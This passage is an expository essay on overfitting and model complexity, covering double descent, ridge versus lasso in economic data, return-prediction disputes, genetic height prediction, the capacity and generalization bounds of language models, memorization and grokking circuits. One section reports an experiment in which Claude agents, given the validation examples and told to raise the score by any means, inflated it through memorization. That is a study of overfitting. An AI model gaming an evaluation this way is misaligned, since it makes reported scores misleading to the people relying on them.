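*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) describes the same division, in which the fit uses the strongest directions to approximate the target and the others to memorize the leftover errors. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty, an effect that Montanari (2025) calls "self-induced" regularization in the lecture slides *Overparametrized models*.

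Fitting the noise is safe for only a few patterns of eigenvalues when the list of directions is infinite and fixed as n grows. The eigenvalues must fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. With λ_i = 1/i² they fall too fast, because r_k is about k and so k* is of the same order as n. In this case, Montanari's formula gives an added error of about σ² for the minimum-norm fit at every sample size. Ridge regression predicts well on the same data, so a small effective dimension doesn't make it safe to fit the noise. Bartlett and colleagues find that many more patterns work when D is finite but far larger than n. A little independent noise in every variable can then make fitting the noise safe, provided its total variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

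In these results, as in the old argument, the number of examples limits what can be learned. There must be far fewer strong directions than examples, and the fit misses whatever part of the outcome depends on the weak directions. But the fitted rule can have many nonzero coefficients, and it may predict well even if it fits noisy data perfectly.

### Double descent

With a fixed number of examples, adding variables often makes the prediction error of the minimum-norm fit rise to a peak, where there are as many variables as examples, and then fall. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this double descent. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) showed that it happens even in linear regression.

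Suppose there are n = 100 examples and D independent normal variables, with the signal spread evenly over all D. The signal and the noise each have variance 1. Below the peak in error near D = n, noise adds D/(n − D − 1) to the error. Above the peak, noise adds n/(D − n − 1), and the fit also misses a share 1 − n/D of the signal.

| Variables (D) | Error from noise | Signal missed | Total excess error |
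|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Near the peak, fitting the data exactly almost always requires very large coefficients. With more variables, there are exact fits with smaller coefficients, and choosing the smallest reduces the prediction error. But the second descent in the table only brings the error down to 1, which the hospital would get by predicting the average for everyone.

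Hastie and colleagues also study a case in which each variable is a noisy reading of a few hidden factors that determine the outcome. In natural settings of this model, the error keeps falling beyond the peak and is lowest when variables vastly outnumber examples. Each new variable is another reading of the same factors, and the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero. A second descent can therefore end in good or useless predictions, and in this case the good ones depend on a low-dimensional cause.

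### Why counting parameters does not measure complexity

A model with n adjustable numbers can generally fit n examples exactly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that it takes about D times as many to do so smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which the predictor's output can change. If a model with p parameters fits noisy data more closely than the noise level, then, leaving aside constants and logarithms,

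$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nD}{p}}$$

The proof counts the functions a model can represent. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the probability that one such function, chosen in advance, matches the noise at n points is tiny, about exp(−nD/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nD/L². The theorem requires parameters of moderate size and inputs on which slowly changing functions are nearly constant, such as points spread evenly over a sphere.

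With 784 variables, a model with as many parameters as examples must have a slope of at least about 28 somewhere if it fits the noise. With 784 times as many parameters, a slope of order 1 can be enough. A simple construction places one smooth bump at each example, which takes n(D + 1) parameters for n examples and D variables. The larger model can therefore have a gentler slope, and we can infer little from its parameter count about which function training has produced.

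Bubeck and Sellke compare the theorem with experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks became accurate and resistant to small malicious changes in the images once they had somewhere between 200,000 and three million parameters. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the theorem predicts a threshold between one and ten million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, since the theorem concerns training error and the experiments measured accuracy on new images. The theorem also doesn't establish that a large, smooth fit predicts well, and its bound doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise.

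### Ridge against lasso in economic data

Economists have tested whether the outcomes they study depend on only a few variables. In a VoxEU column, Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri describe a model that allows either few or many variables to matter. An unknown fraction q of the variables is relevant, and the model shrinks the estimated effects of those variables towards zero by an amount that is also unknown. The data determine which values of q are plausible. Without the shrinkage, large values of q would seem implausible merely because the model would overfit.

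The economists applied the model to six well-known datasets, two each from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. The data supported a sparse model for only one, on crime rates in US states, where one variable entered the model 65% of the time and the others rarely did. For economic growth across countries and for the US stock market's return, the preferred model used every variable. For US economic activity, models with about a quarter of the variables fitted best, but many different subsets of that size predicted about equally well. Clear sparsity appeared in all six datasets only when the economists built a strong preference for small models into the analysis.

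Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, reanalysed five of these datasets and added one on individual firms' returns. They suggest that the lasso does badly in economics because the effects are weak, whether or not the true model is sparse. Weak effects are common in published work. In 2022, a quarter of the R² values (the share of the outcome's variation that a model accounts for) in leading economics journals were below 9.7%, and a quarter of those in finance journals were below 5.8%.

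Suppose 50 of 1,000 independent variables each have an effect of 0.05, the noise has variance 1, and there are 1,000 examples. A lasso penalty strong enough to exclude chance correlations removes estimated effects below about 0.12, so it drops nearly all of the 50. Ridge regression keeps every variable, shrinks all the coefficients heavily, and recovers about a tenth of the signal. Ridge predicts better here even though 95% of the coefficients are zero, so its better predictions are not evidence that most variables have an effect.

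Shen and Xiu define weak signals as those for which always predicting zero is already close to the best possible. Ridge regression beats that baseline across a wide range of penalties, but only slightly, while the best lasso becomes equivalent to predicting zero. For outcomes like these, ridge is a better choice than the lasso, contrary to the bet on sparsity, although the bet's premise that no method will do well is nearly correct.

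### The virtue of complexity in stock returns

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) made a much stronger claim for large models. They turned 15 standard predictors of the US stock market into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear combinations, then fitted these to as few as 12 months of returns at a time, with or without a ridge penalty. Investing according to the forecasts raised the annualized Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe investment, divided by its volatility) by about 0.47 compared with holding the market. The strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

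Their theory assumes that returns follow an unknown smooth function of the predictors. Adding nonlinear combinations of the predictors improves the approximation to this function, and they prove that beyond the peak this gain outweighs the difficulty of estimating more coefficients. A function of a few variables can also need many terms, so they don't infer that returns have many causes. Most of the models were also inaccurate by the usual measure. Their R² on new data was strongly negative, which means that their squared error was larger than that of a constant forecast. An investor can still profit from forecasts that are far too large if they tend to have the right sign.

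Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found a simpler source for the profits. With more variables than examples, the minimum-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns, and the weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble the current ones. Predictors such as the ratio of dividends to prices change slowly, so the most recent months get the most weight. When the predictors are volatile, every past month resembles the current one less, so all the weights shrink. The model therefore buys after recent gains and holds less in turbulent times, whatever patterns the training returns contain. Nagel tested this by altering the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The model kept buying after gains and earned less than its market exposure justified. When he instead removed most of the predictive information from the 15 predictors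 but kept their persistence and volatility, the strategy did almost as well as before.

Malamud and Kelly replied in November 2025. Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, hold that the criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. A month later, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argued that a poor R² on new data can hide real predictability, because a method with many variables pays a large price for fitting noise. They call that price L. It depends only on the predictors, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing the truth, and the R² of a forecaster who knew the true function is at least

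$$\frac{R^2+L}{1+L}$$

For example, if L is 0.5 and the measured R² is −0.2, the true R² is at least 0.2. For US market returns, Chen and colleagues report that the true R² is at least 20%, although the best existing methods reach 1 to 2% for monthly returns. The bound assumes noise with constant variance, which is doubtful for stock returns. Even if the bound is right, the predictability is of little use until someone finds a method that can learn it from existing data.

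Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found the double-descent curve in the same kind of data. The error of the minimum-norm fit peaked when there were as many variables as months and then declined, but it never fell below the error of predicting the average past return. The table of unrelated variables shows a similar pattern, and Guo and colleagues prove that the curve appears even when the predictors carry no information. In that case the best ridge penalty is infinite, which reduces the model to the historical average. A model with 1,000 variables and a very large penalty has about one effective degree of freedom, fewer than the 16 of an unpenalized model with 15 variables and an intercept.

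Guo and colleagues also trace the original strategy's profits to how Kelly and colleagues fitted their model. They had left out an intercept and hadn't centred the variables, so the model's forecasts were correlated with the historical average. After centring, the forecasting power disappeared. The critics have the stronger case so far, because Nagel showed, using altered returns, that the model would make the same trades if the pattern it supposedly learned were reversed.

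### Predicting height from thousands of genetic variants

Height is a much clearer success. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues estimated from 3,925 people that about 295,000 common genetic variants together account for 45% of the variation in height. The sample was large enough to estimate this total but far too small to estimate each variant's effect well enough to predict anyone's height accurately.

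A short calculation shows how many people that takes. Suppose M independent variants share a fraction h² of the variation in height, each with a small random effect. The effects then have a variance of h²/M, and a sample of n people estimates each with an error variance of about 1/n. The best shrinkage recovers a share of the signal equal to

$$\frac{n}{n+M/h^2}$$

People inherit neighbouring variants together, so geneticists treat the genome as about 60,000 independent stretches. The effective dimension is again far below the number of variables. With h² = 0.45, recovering half of the signal takes about 133,000 people. Yang's sample would recover 3% of the signal.

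The history of height prediction fits this well. In 2014 Andrew Wood and colleagues combined data on 253,000 people and found that about 9,500 variants accounted for 29% of the variation in height. The formula also gives 29%, which is 65% of the 45% available. In 2018 Louis Lello, Stephen Hsu and colleagues trained a predictor on nearly half a million people. It accounted for about 40% of the variation in people outside the training data, and its predictions were usually within a few centimetres. Height prediction began to work well once studies included a few hundred thousand people.

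Lello and colleagues used the lasso, which kept about 20,000 variants. That is few compared with the millions in the genome, even though height is usually considered a dense trait. Many of the 20,000 probably don't affect height themselves but are inherited together with nearby variants that do. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations, which is one reason such predictors do worse in populations other than the one they were fitted to. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues, with data on 5.4 million people, found 12,111 variants that accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10 to 20% in other groups.

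### Gelman's reply to the bet

In *Andrew Gelman's contribution to the discussion* (2026), Gelman objects to the bet, arguing that a dense world has no discrete model to recover. He bases this objection on social science, where he sees the underlying model as a continuous mix of effects. He expects chemistry and image reconstruction to be different, since a substance contains particular compounds and a street scene contains particular cars.

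Gelman still sees practical reasons to use sparse models. They can be faster to compute and easier to understand, and their conclusions can depend less on the details of the penalty. He doesn't accept that sparse models are less prone to overfitting, because a strong penalty on a dense model also prevents overfitting, as in the ridge examples.

Gelman concedes that some effects may be indistinguishable from noise with realistic amounts of data, and he does not guarantee that a dense method will predict well anyway. When the signal is spread across 10,000 unrelated measurements, a model fit to 100 patients loses 99% of it. Height prediction succeeded without a short list of predictors, but it required data from hundreds of thousands of people.

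## How much structure the argument requires of models trained on trillions of words

Language models are trained to predict the next token from the text before it on trillions of examples, compared with the hundreds of thousands used to predict height. A predictor can learn only a limited amount from each example, so the argument from limited data still allows a predictor trained on this much data to be extremely complicated.

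### A budget that grows with the data

A program produces a trained model by starting from random numbers and processing the training data. The program and the random seed are short, so nearly all the information in the model's parameters, or weights, comes from the data. The weights can hold no more information about the data than the data contain, and no more than their own size in bits.

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, turn a limit of this kind into an error bound. Their learner averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings of a network, giving more weight to settings that have predicted the data well so far. They measure its loss as the number of bits needed to encode each outcome using its predictions. Suppose that a fraction 2^(-K) of the settings predict within ε² bits per outcome of the truth. After n outcomes, the learner's average loss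 exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{K}{n}$$

K is the number of bits needed to pick out the settings close to the truth, and it can grow in proportion to n without raising the bound. If we tolerate a K/n of 0.1 bits, the hospital's 100 patients allow 10 bits, enough to choose among about 1,000 rules. Choosing five measurements out of 10,000 takes about 60 bits, which is too many for 100 patients but far fewer than the two trillion bits that twenty trillion tokens allow.

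K can also be much smaller than the number of parameters, because many parameter settings of a deep network compute the same function. Feder and colleagues consider a function simple if a large share of the settings compute it. Their bound assumes that one of the settings matches the truth exactly, which is doubtful for real text.

### How much a parameter can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the weights can store by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has stored part of a string gives it a higher probability, so the string takes fewer bits to encode. Morris and colleagues added up these savings and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million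 parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, or the content of some 36,000 strings.

The overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying it to models with billions is an extrapolation. Estimates also vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from the same kind of test. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00, possibly an underestimate, for a small set of weights added to an existing model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. The calculations below use 3.6, and using 0.78 instead would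 make the capacities almost five times smaller.

### The ratio for recent models

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives exact parameter and token counts for six open models. DeepSeek gives the parameter counts of its two V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives their token counts.

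| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity in bits | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 630 | 125 billion | 0.006 bits |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 1.0 trillion | 0.03 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 5.8 trillion | 0.17 bits |

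The training text contains far more information than these models can hold. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters encoded news articles published after its release at 0.60 bits per byte, or 2.4 bits per token at about four bytes per token. At that rate, the smaller K2-Horizon model can hold about 0.24% of the content of its training text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 7%.

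The bet on sparsity example had 100 patients and five nonzero coefficients, or twenty patients per coefficient. The smaller K2-Horizon model had 630 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 100 patients would be too few for even one coefficient. Tokens are less independent than patients, so the comparison is rough, but relative to its data the model has fewer degrees of freedom than the five-variable rule. Its 34.8 billion parameters, which have room for about 16 gigabytes of learned content, are few only relative to that data.

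Token counts can overstate how much information the training data supply. K2-Horizon's pre-training data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which may largely repeat what other text already contains. But even if only a third of the 375B model's training tokens contained anything new, the model's capacity would be about 0.27 bits per new token.

### Certifying that language models are compressed

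A trained model may use only part of its capacity. To find out how much it uses, researchers try to encode the model in as few bits as possible. A short encoding also guarantees that training loss is close to loss on new text, by the bound for predictors that fit in K bits.

The length of the code must include the model's weights. Greene's smallest model encodes news in 0.80 bits per byte, while zstd, an ordinary compression program, needs 2.47. But the model's weights take up 600 megabytes, so it saves space over zstd only on more than about 2.9 gigabytes of text.

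*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees for language models that were better than the loss from random guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent. They trained their models in compressed form from the start. The weights began as random numbers from a known seed, and training adjusted only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map expanded into changes to the weights, so only the list counts toward the code. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions, since a model that gives a token a probability of zero can have an infinite loss.

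For a compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the loss was guaranteed to be at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 bits for guessing. That narrows the uncertainty from about 50,000 equally likely tokens to about 4,500. An ordinary model of the same design has a loss of 4.35 bits on new text, equivalent to about 20 equally likely tokens, but its guarantee was 70.76 bits, which is worse than guessing. The compressed model's loss on new text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences, so we learn little about good models from its guarantee. The guarantee did not get worse with size, however, and was 12.01 bits for a model with 849 million parameters.

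*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example. Tokens depend on one another, but the next token is still a random draw given the text before it, which is enough for a bound. With so many more examples, the paper could use ordinary models and compress them only by rounding each weight to 2, 3 or 4 bits after training. The largest model, LLaMA2-70B, takes about 140 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, and the dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens. The paper's formula then allows a gap of about 3 to 4 bits per token between training loss and expected loss. The guarantee covers new draws of the next token only in contexts that occur in the training text.

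Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a tighter bound by using the fact that a good model's loss varies little from token to token. If the code takes C nats per training token (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the vocabulary has V tokens, the gap is at most

$$C\ln V+\sqrt{2C}+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\text{rounding cost}$$

where Σ measures how much the loss varies, and the rounding cost is the loss added by storing the weights in fewer bits. In their example, the model has 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per weight, which makes C about 0.1. The gap is then about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of around 2. Guessing would cost about 11. Most of the gap comes from the first two terms, which shrink as the number of tokens per parameter grows. For the K2-Horizon 32B model's 630 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 0.23 nats,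 if rounding costs no more than the 0.1 nats in their example.

Rounding the weights gives a code whose length grows with the number of parameters, however little the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording how a model learned. A student model generates random candidates for its own training data, a stronger teacher model selects among them, and the code records only the selections. Anyone with the student's starting weights and this record can reproduce the trained student. If the student gives two words equal odds and the teacher gives one of them a 90% probability, the selection takes about 0.53 bits. If the teacher also gives them equal odds, it takes almost none. Writing down the word itself would take a full bit in both cases, so this code leaves out the randomness of the text.

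At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per token, while the best rounding methods need up to 4 bits per parameter. Larger models with the same loss had shorter codes. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters. The code also correctly predicts that models gradually overfit when they train on the same data several times, since repetition adds no data. The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher it closely follows. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without encoding a model, which can be prohibitively slow.

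These results support a version of the five-step argument for language models. Some accurate models of text are far shorter than the text itself, so text must have a great deal of regularity. But even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes nearly a gigabyte to describe.

### Research strategies that fit in a few tokens

The budget also includes choices about the training procedure, such as the architecture and the learning rate. Researchers make these choices by trying many options on the same validation set of held-out examples. They could end up fitting the quirks of that set, but in practice heavily reused benchmarks have remained informative. *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?* (Roth, 2026) attributes this to strategies so compressible that they cannot encode memorized details of the benchmark.

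*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the experiment behind Roth's article. An AI agent, the explorer, repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. Whenever the score reached a new best, a second agent summarized the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data, and trained its own model. All three agents were instances of Anthropic's model Claude. Across eight datasets, which included census data, images and text, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In one language-modelling run, a strategy with about 30 non-default choices could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one. With an empty summary, the reproducer only matched the explorer's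 first attempt.

Bertran and colleagues also tried giving the explorer one bit per attempt instead of a score, indicating whether the new model beat the previous best. The explorer did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. Limiting the feedback also bounds the gap between the final model's validation score and its true accuracy. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible records of feedback at the last improvement. For a validation set of 5,000 examples, the simplest version of the bound limits the gap to 4.7 percentage points.

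They tested their explanation by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. A reproducer with a 128-token summary failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Advantages that came from memorizing the validation set did not fit in the summary.

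The summaries are short because the reader already knows machine learning. "Muon", for example, names an optimizer that would take pages to explain to a beginner. Thirty-two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 amount to about 500 bits, but decoding them relies on what Claude learned in training. If Claude had seen the benchmarks during training, information could also have bypassed the summary, and Bertran and colleagues do not fully rule this out. The result shows that the choice of strategy uses very little of the budget. The trained model still gets almost all its content from the training data.

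### Why the best predictor may have to store single examples

Some of what a model learns from its training data can't be compressed. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when many kinds of cases are rare, the most accurate predictor has to store individual examples.

Suppose an app names beetles from photographs. Half of all photographs show common species, and the other half are spread evenly over 20,000 rare ones, so each rare species appears in one photograph out of 40,000. Two photographs of the same species look alike, but nothing about a beetle's appearance reveals its name. With 40,000 training photographs, each rare species appears once on average. About 7,360 rare species appear exactly once, about 5,280 more than once, and about 7,360 not at all.

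An app that stores every name it has seen is right about 82% of the time. An app that ignores names it has seen only once, because a single example might be a mistake, is right about 63% of the time. Each of the 7,360 species seen only once has a 1/40,000 chance of being the one in the next photograph, so ignoring them loses 18 points that no general rule can recover.

The benefit of storing rare cases depends on how rare they are. If 1% of photographs came instead from a billion species that hardly ever recur, about 400 of the training photographs would show one of them, but storing all their names would improve accuracy by only about 4 in a billion. Feldman points out that the learner can't tell from a single photograph whether a species is rare or almost unique. Storing the name does almost no harm if the species never appears again, and it helps if it does. So as long as there are enough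 species with frequencies of about 1/n, the best policy is to store them all. Privacy methods that limit the influence of any one example therefore reduce accuracy, especially on rare groups.

The five-step argument also gives the wrong answer in this case. Storing the names of about 12,600 rare species takes about 180,000 bits, or 4.5 bits per training photograph, so the K-bit bound guarantees nothing. Yet no other predictor does better, and the app's 82% accuracy does not mean that beetle names follow a simple rule. The limited data do imply that the app can't learn more names than appear in its training data.

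Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers in 2020. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. If 95% of the first group and 20% of the second label the image correctly, the image's memorization score is 0.75. Many images in standard datasets had high scores, and removing them from training lowered accuracy on new images. They also found memorized training images that each strongly affected the prediction for a single, very similar test image, as the theory predicts. Some of the memorized images were mislabelled or ambiguous, so a high score does not show that memorizing an image is useful.

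### What large models store

Language models have far too little capacity to store most of their training text. The K2-Horizon 32B model's capacity is about 0.37 bits for each 64-token passage of its training text, while such a passage contains about 150 bits that a good model cannot predict. Even if the model used all its capacity for copying, it could store only about one passage in 420.

Morris and colleagues found the effect of this shortage in experiments with real text. They tested how well an attacker could tell from a model's loss whether a passage had been in its training data, with random guessing scoring 50%. The attacker scored about 96% against a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million sequences, or about 300 bits of capacity per sequence. Against a model of the same size trained on 171 million sequences, or about 33 bits each, the score was about 55%. When the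 training set was large and free of duplicates, models also reproduced training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so the passages they did reproduce were probably predictable rather than stored.

These are averages, and a model can still store particular passages, especially ones that appear many times. Feldman's argument requires it to store only the rare facts that are useful, such as the birthplace of a minor politician. Storing such facts takes a lot of capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters.

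Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found that as they compressed models, recall of memorized facts deteriorated faster than recognition of structured patterns. Both facts and patterns contribute to accurate prediction, but only the patterns have a short description. A bound on the total number of bits can't show how a model divides its capacity between them.

### Prediction from nearby examples

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein went further in 2020 and argued that a network may not need simple rules. They compared learning to evolution, which fits organisms to their environment without understanding it. In their view, a network with enough parameters and a dense enough sample of the world can predict by fitting the examples near each new case, as brains may also do. Such a network predicts well only within the range of its training data. If they are right, researchers who look inside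 the network for a few underlying rules may not find any.

Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun objected in 2021 that in high dimensions, new inputs almost never fall among the old ones. They count an input as lying among the examples if it is a weighted average of them, which means that it lies inside the smallest convex region that contains them all. A short argument shows why this is rare. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly through a D-dimensional ball of radius 1, and draw a smaller ball around the midpoint between each example and the centre, just large enough to touch both. Any weighted average of the examples lies inside at least one of these smaller balls. Each has at most a fraction 2^(-D) of the large ball's volume, so with n examples

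$$P(\text{new input lies among the old}) \le \frac{n}{2^D}$$

For a trillion examples in 100 dimensions, this is less than 10⁻¹⁸. Balestriero and colleagues found that real test images also fall outside the region, both in pixel space and in a trained network's internal representations. This can happen even when the data has a low intrinsic dimension, because the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a one-dimensional curve can bend through thousands of dimensions.

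The objection is correct that new points are generally not weighted averages of existing ones, but local fitting doesn't need them to be. A point on a circle never lies inside a polygon whose corners are other points on the circle. Similarly, a photograph of the car from a new angle is generally not an average of the existing photographs, but copying the outcome from the nearest one can still work very well.

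Local fitting still needs close neighbours, though. If a trillion examples are spread evenly over a surface of size 1 with intrinsic dimension d, the typical distance between neighbours is about 0.004 for d = 5, 0.25 for d = 20 and 0.76 for d = 100. A trillion examples are therefore dense only if the intrinsic dimension is low. If it isn't, the outcome must change very slowly, or the network must use some regularity that connects distant examples. Hasson and colleagues' account doesn't require parsimony by components, meaning a small set of rules, but it still needs a tight constraint on the data or the function.

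## What trained networks have been found to contain

Hasson and colleagues expect a network to fit a dense set of examples, while a reader persuaded by the five-step argument would expect a few compact rules. Researchers can check by examining a trained network's activations, the numbers its neurons output as it processes an input. They do this in two main ways. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, fitted to predict some quantity from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change or remove part of the activations and measure the effect on the output. This tests whether the network uses that part, but only for the changes they try.

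### Addition on a clock face

The clearest case of a compact rule comes from addition on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network soon fitted these roughly 3,800 sums perfectly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

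Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It combines the angles for a and b using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer c a score of about

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

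Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

Interventions give strong evidence that the network's output depends on its 512 neurons almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The loss fell by half when Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside these directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed only these directions, which is worse than the 4.73 for random guessing. Specifying five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits, although the network has more than 200,000 weights.

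Other networks learn similar solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes sparse frequencies in networks that read their input one item at a time, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found the same features in networks that generalized steadily, without the delay. But this task has an exact mathematical solution that people already knew, and interpreting the network took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues expect larger models to use more and larger circuits (groups of neurons that carry out a computation), which would take automated methods to interpret.

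### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

The number of neurons that carry out a rule depends on the training method. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on a clock face with 31 hours. Every training method that led to grokking produced the same sine-and-cosine algorithm. They counted the neurons in use by dividing the squared sum of the neurons' outgoing weights by the sum of the squared weights, as Bartlett and colleagues do with eigenvalues to count weak directions.

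With a standard training method, the network used about 154 neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the training signal so that it was equally strong for every neuron, the count rose to about 254. Accuracy on new sums was 99.8% with the standard method and 97.6% with the rescaled signal. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the counts were 332 and 2,046. An analyst who judged simplicity by the number of active neurons would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that run the same algorithm.

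The spread-out circuits worked better after random neurons were deleted, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle.

### Fine-tuning in a few directions

Researchers have also measured how much a trained network has to change during fine-tuning, when it learns a new task. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta fine-tuned language models by training only a short list of numbers, a method Lotfi and colleagues later used for compression. With a list of 200 numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models generally needed shorter lists.

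The 90% is a modest result because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in that test do mean the same thing, so always answering yes scores about 67%. If ordinary fine-tuning scores 87%, then 90% of that is 78%, roughly halfway between 67% and 87%. The 200 numbers also work only together with the pretrained weights, so they measure how little the new task adds to what the model has already learned.

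Fine-tuning in few directions has since become routine. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, which adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 have about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 17 million in the full matrix. In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported that LoRA matches ordinary fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind when the dataset contains more information than the added matrices can store. So fine-tuning needs few directions at least partly because it uses little data.

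### A shared path through prediction space

Networks can also be compared by their outputs alone. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimizer, regularization and starting weights. They described each network by the probabilities it gave to ten classes for each of 50,000 training images. Each set of ten probabilities sums to one, so a description contains 450,000 independent numbers. They recorded these probabilities about 70 times during each run, which gave 151,407 descriptions.

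They then looked for a low-dimensional space that preserves the distances between these snapshots. Three dimensions captured 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the distances are preserved, and 50 captured 98%. For predictions on new images, the figures were 63% and 95%. A large network followed nearly the same path as a small one of similar design, but faster. Networks that had first memorized random labels soon joined the same path when they were then trained on the true ones.

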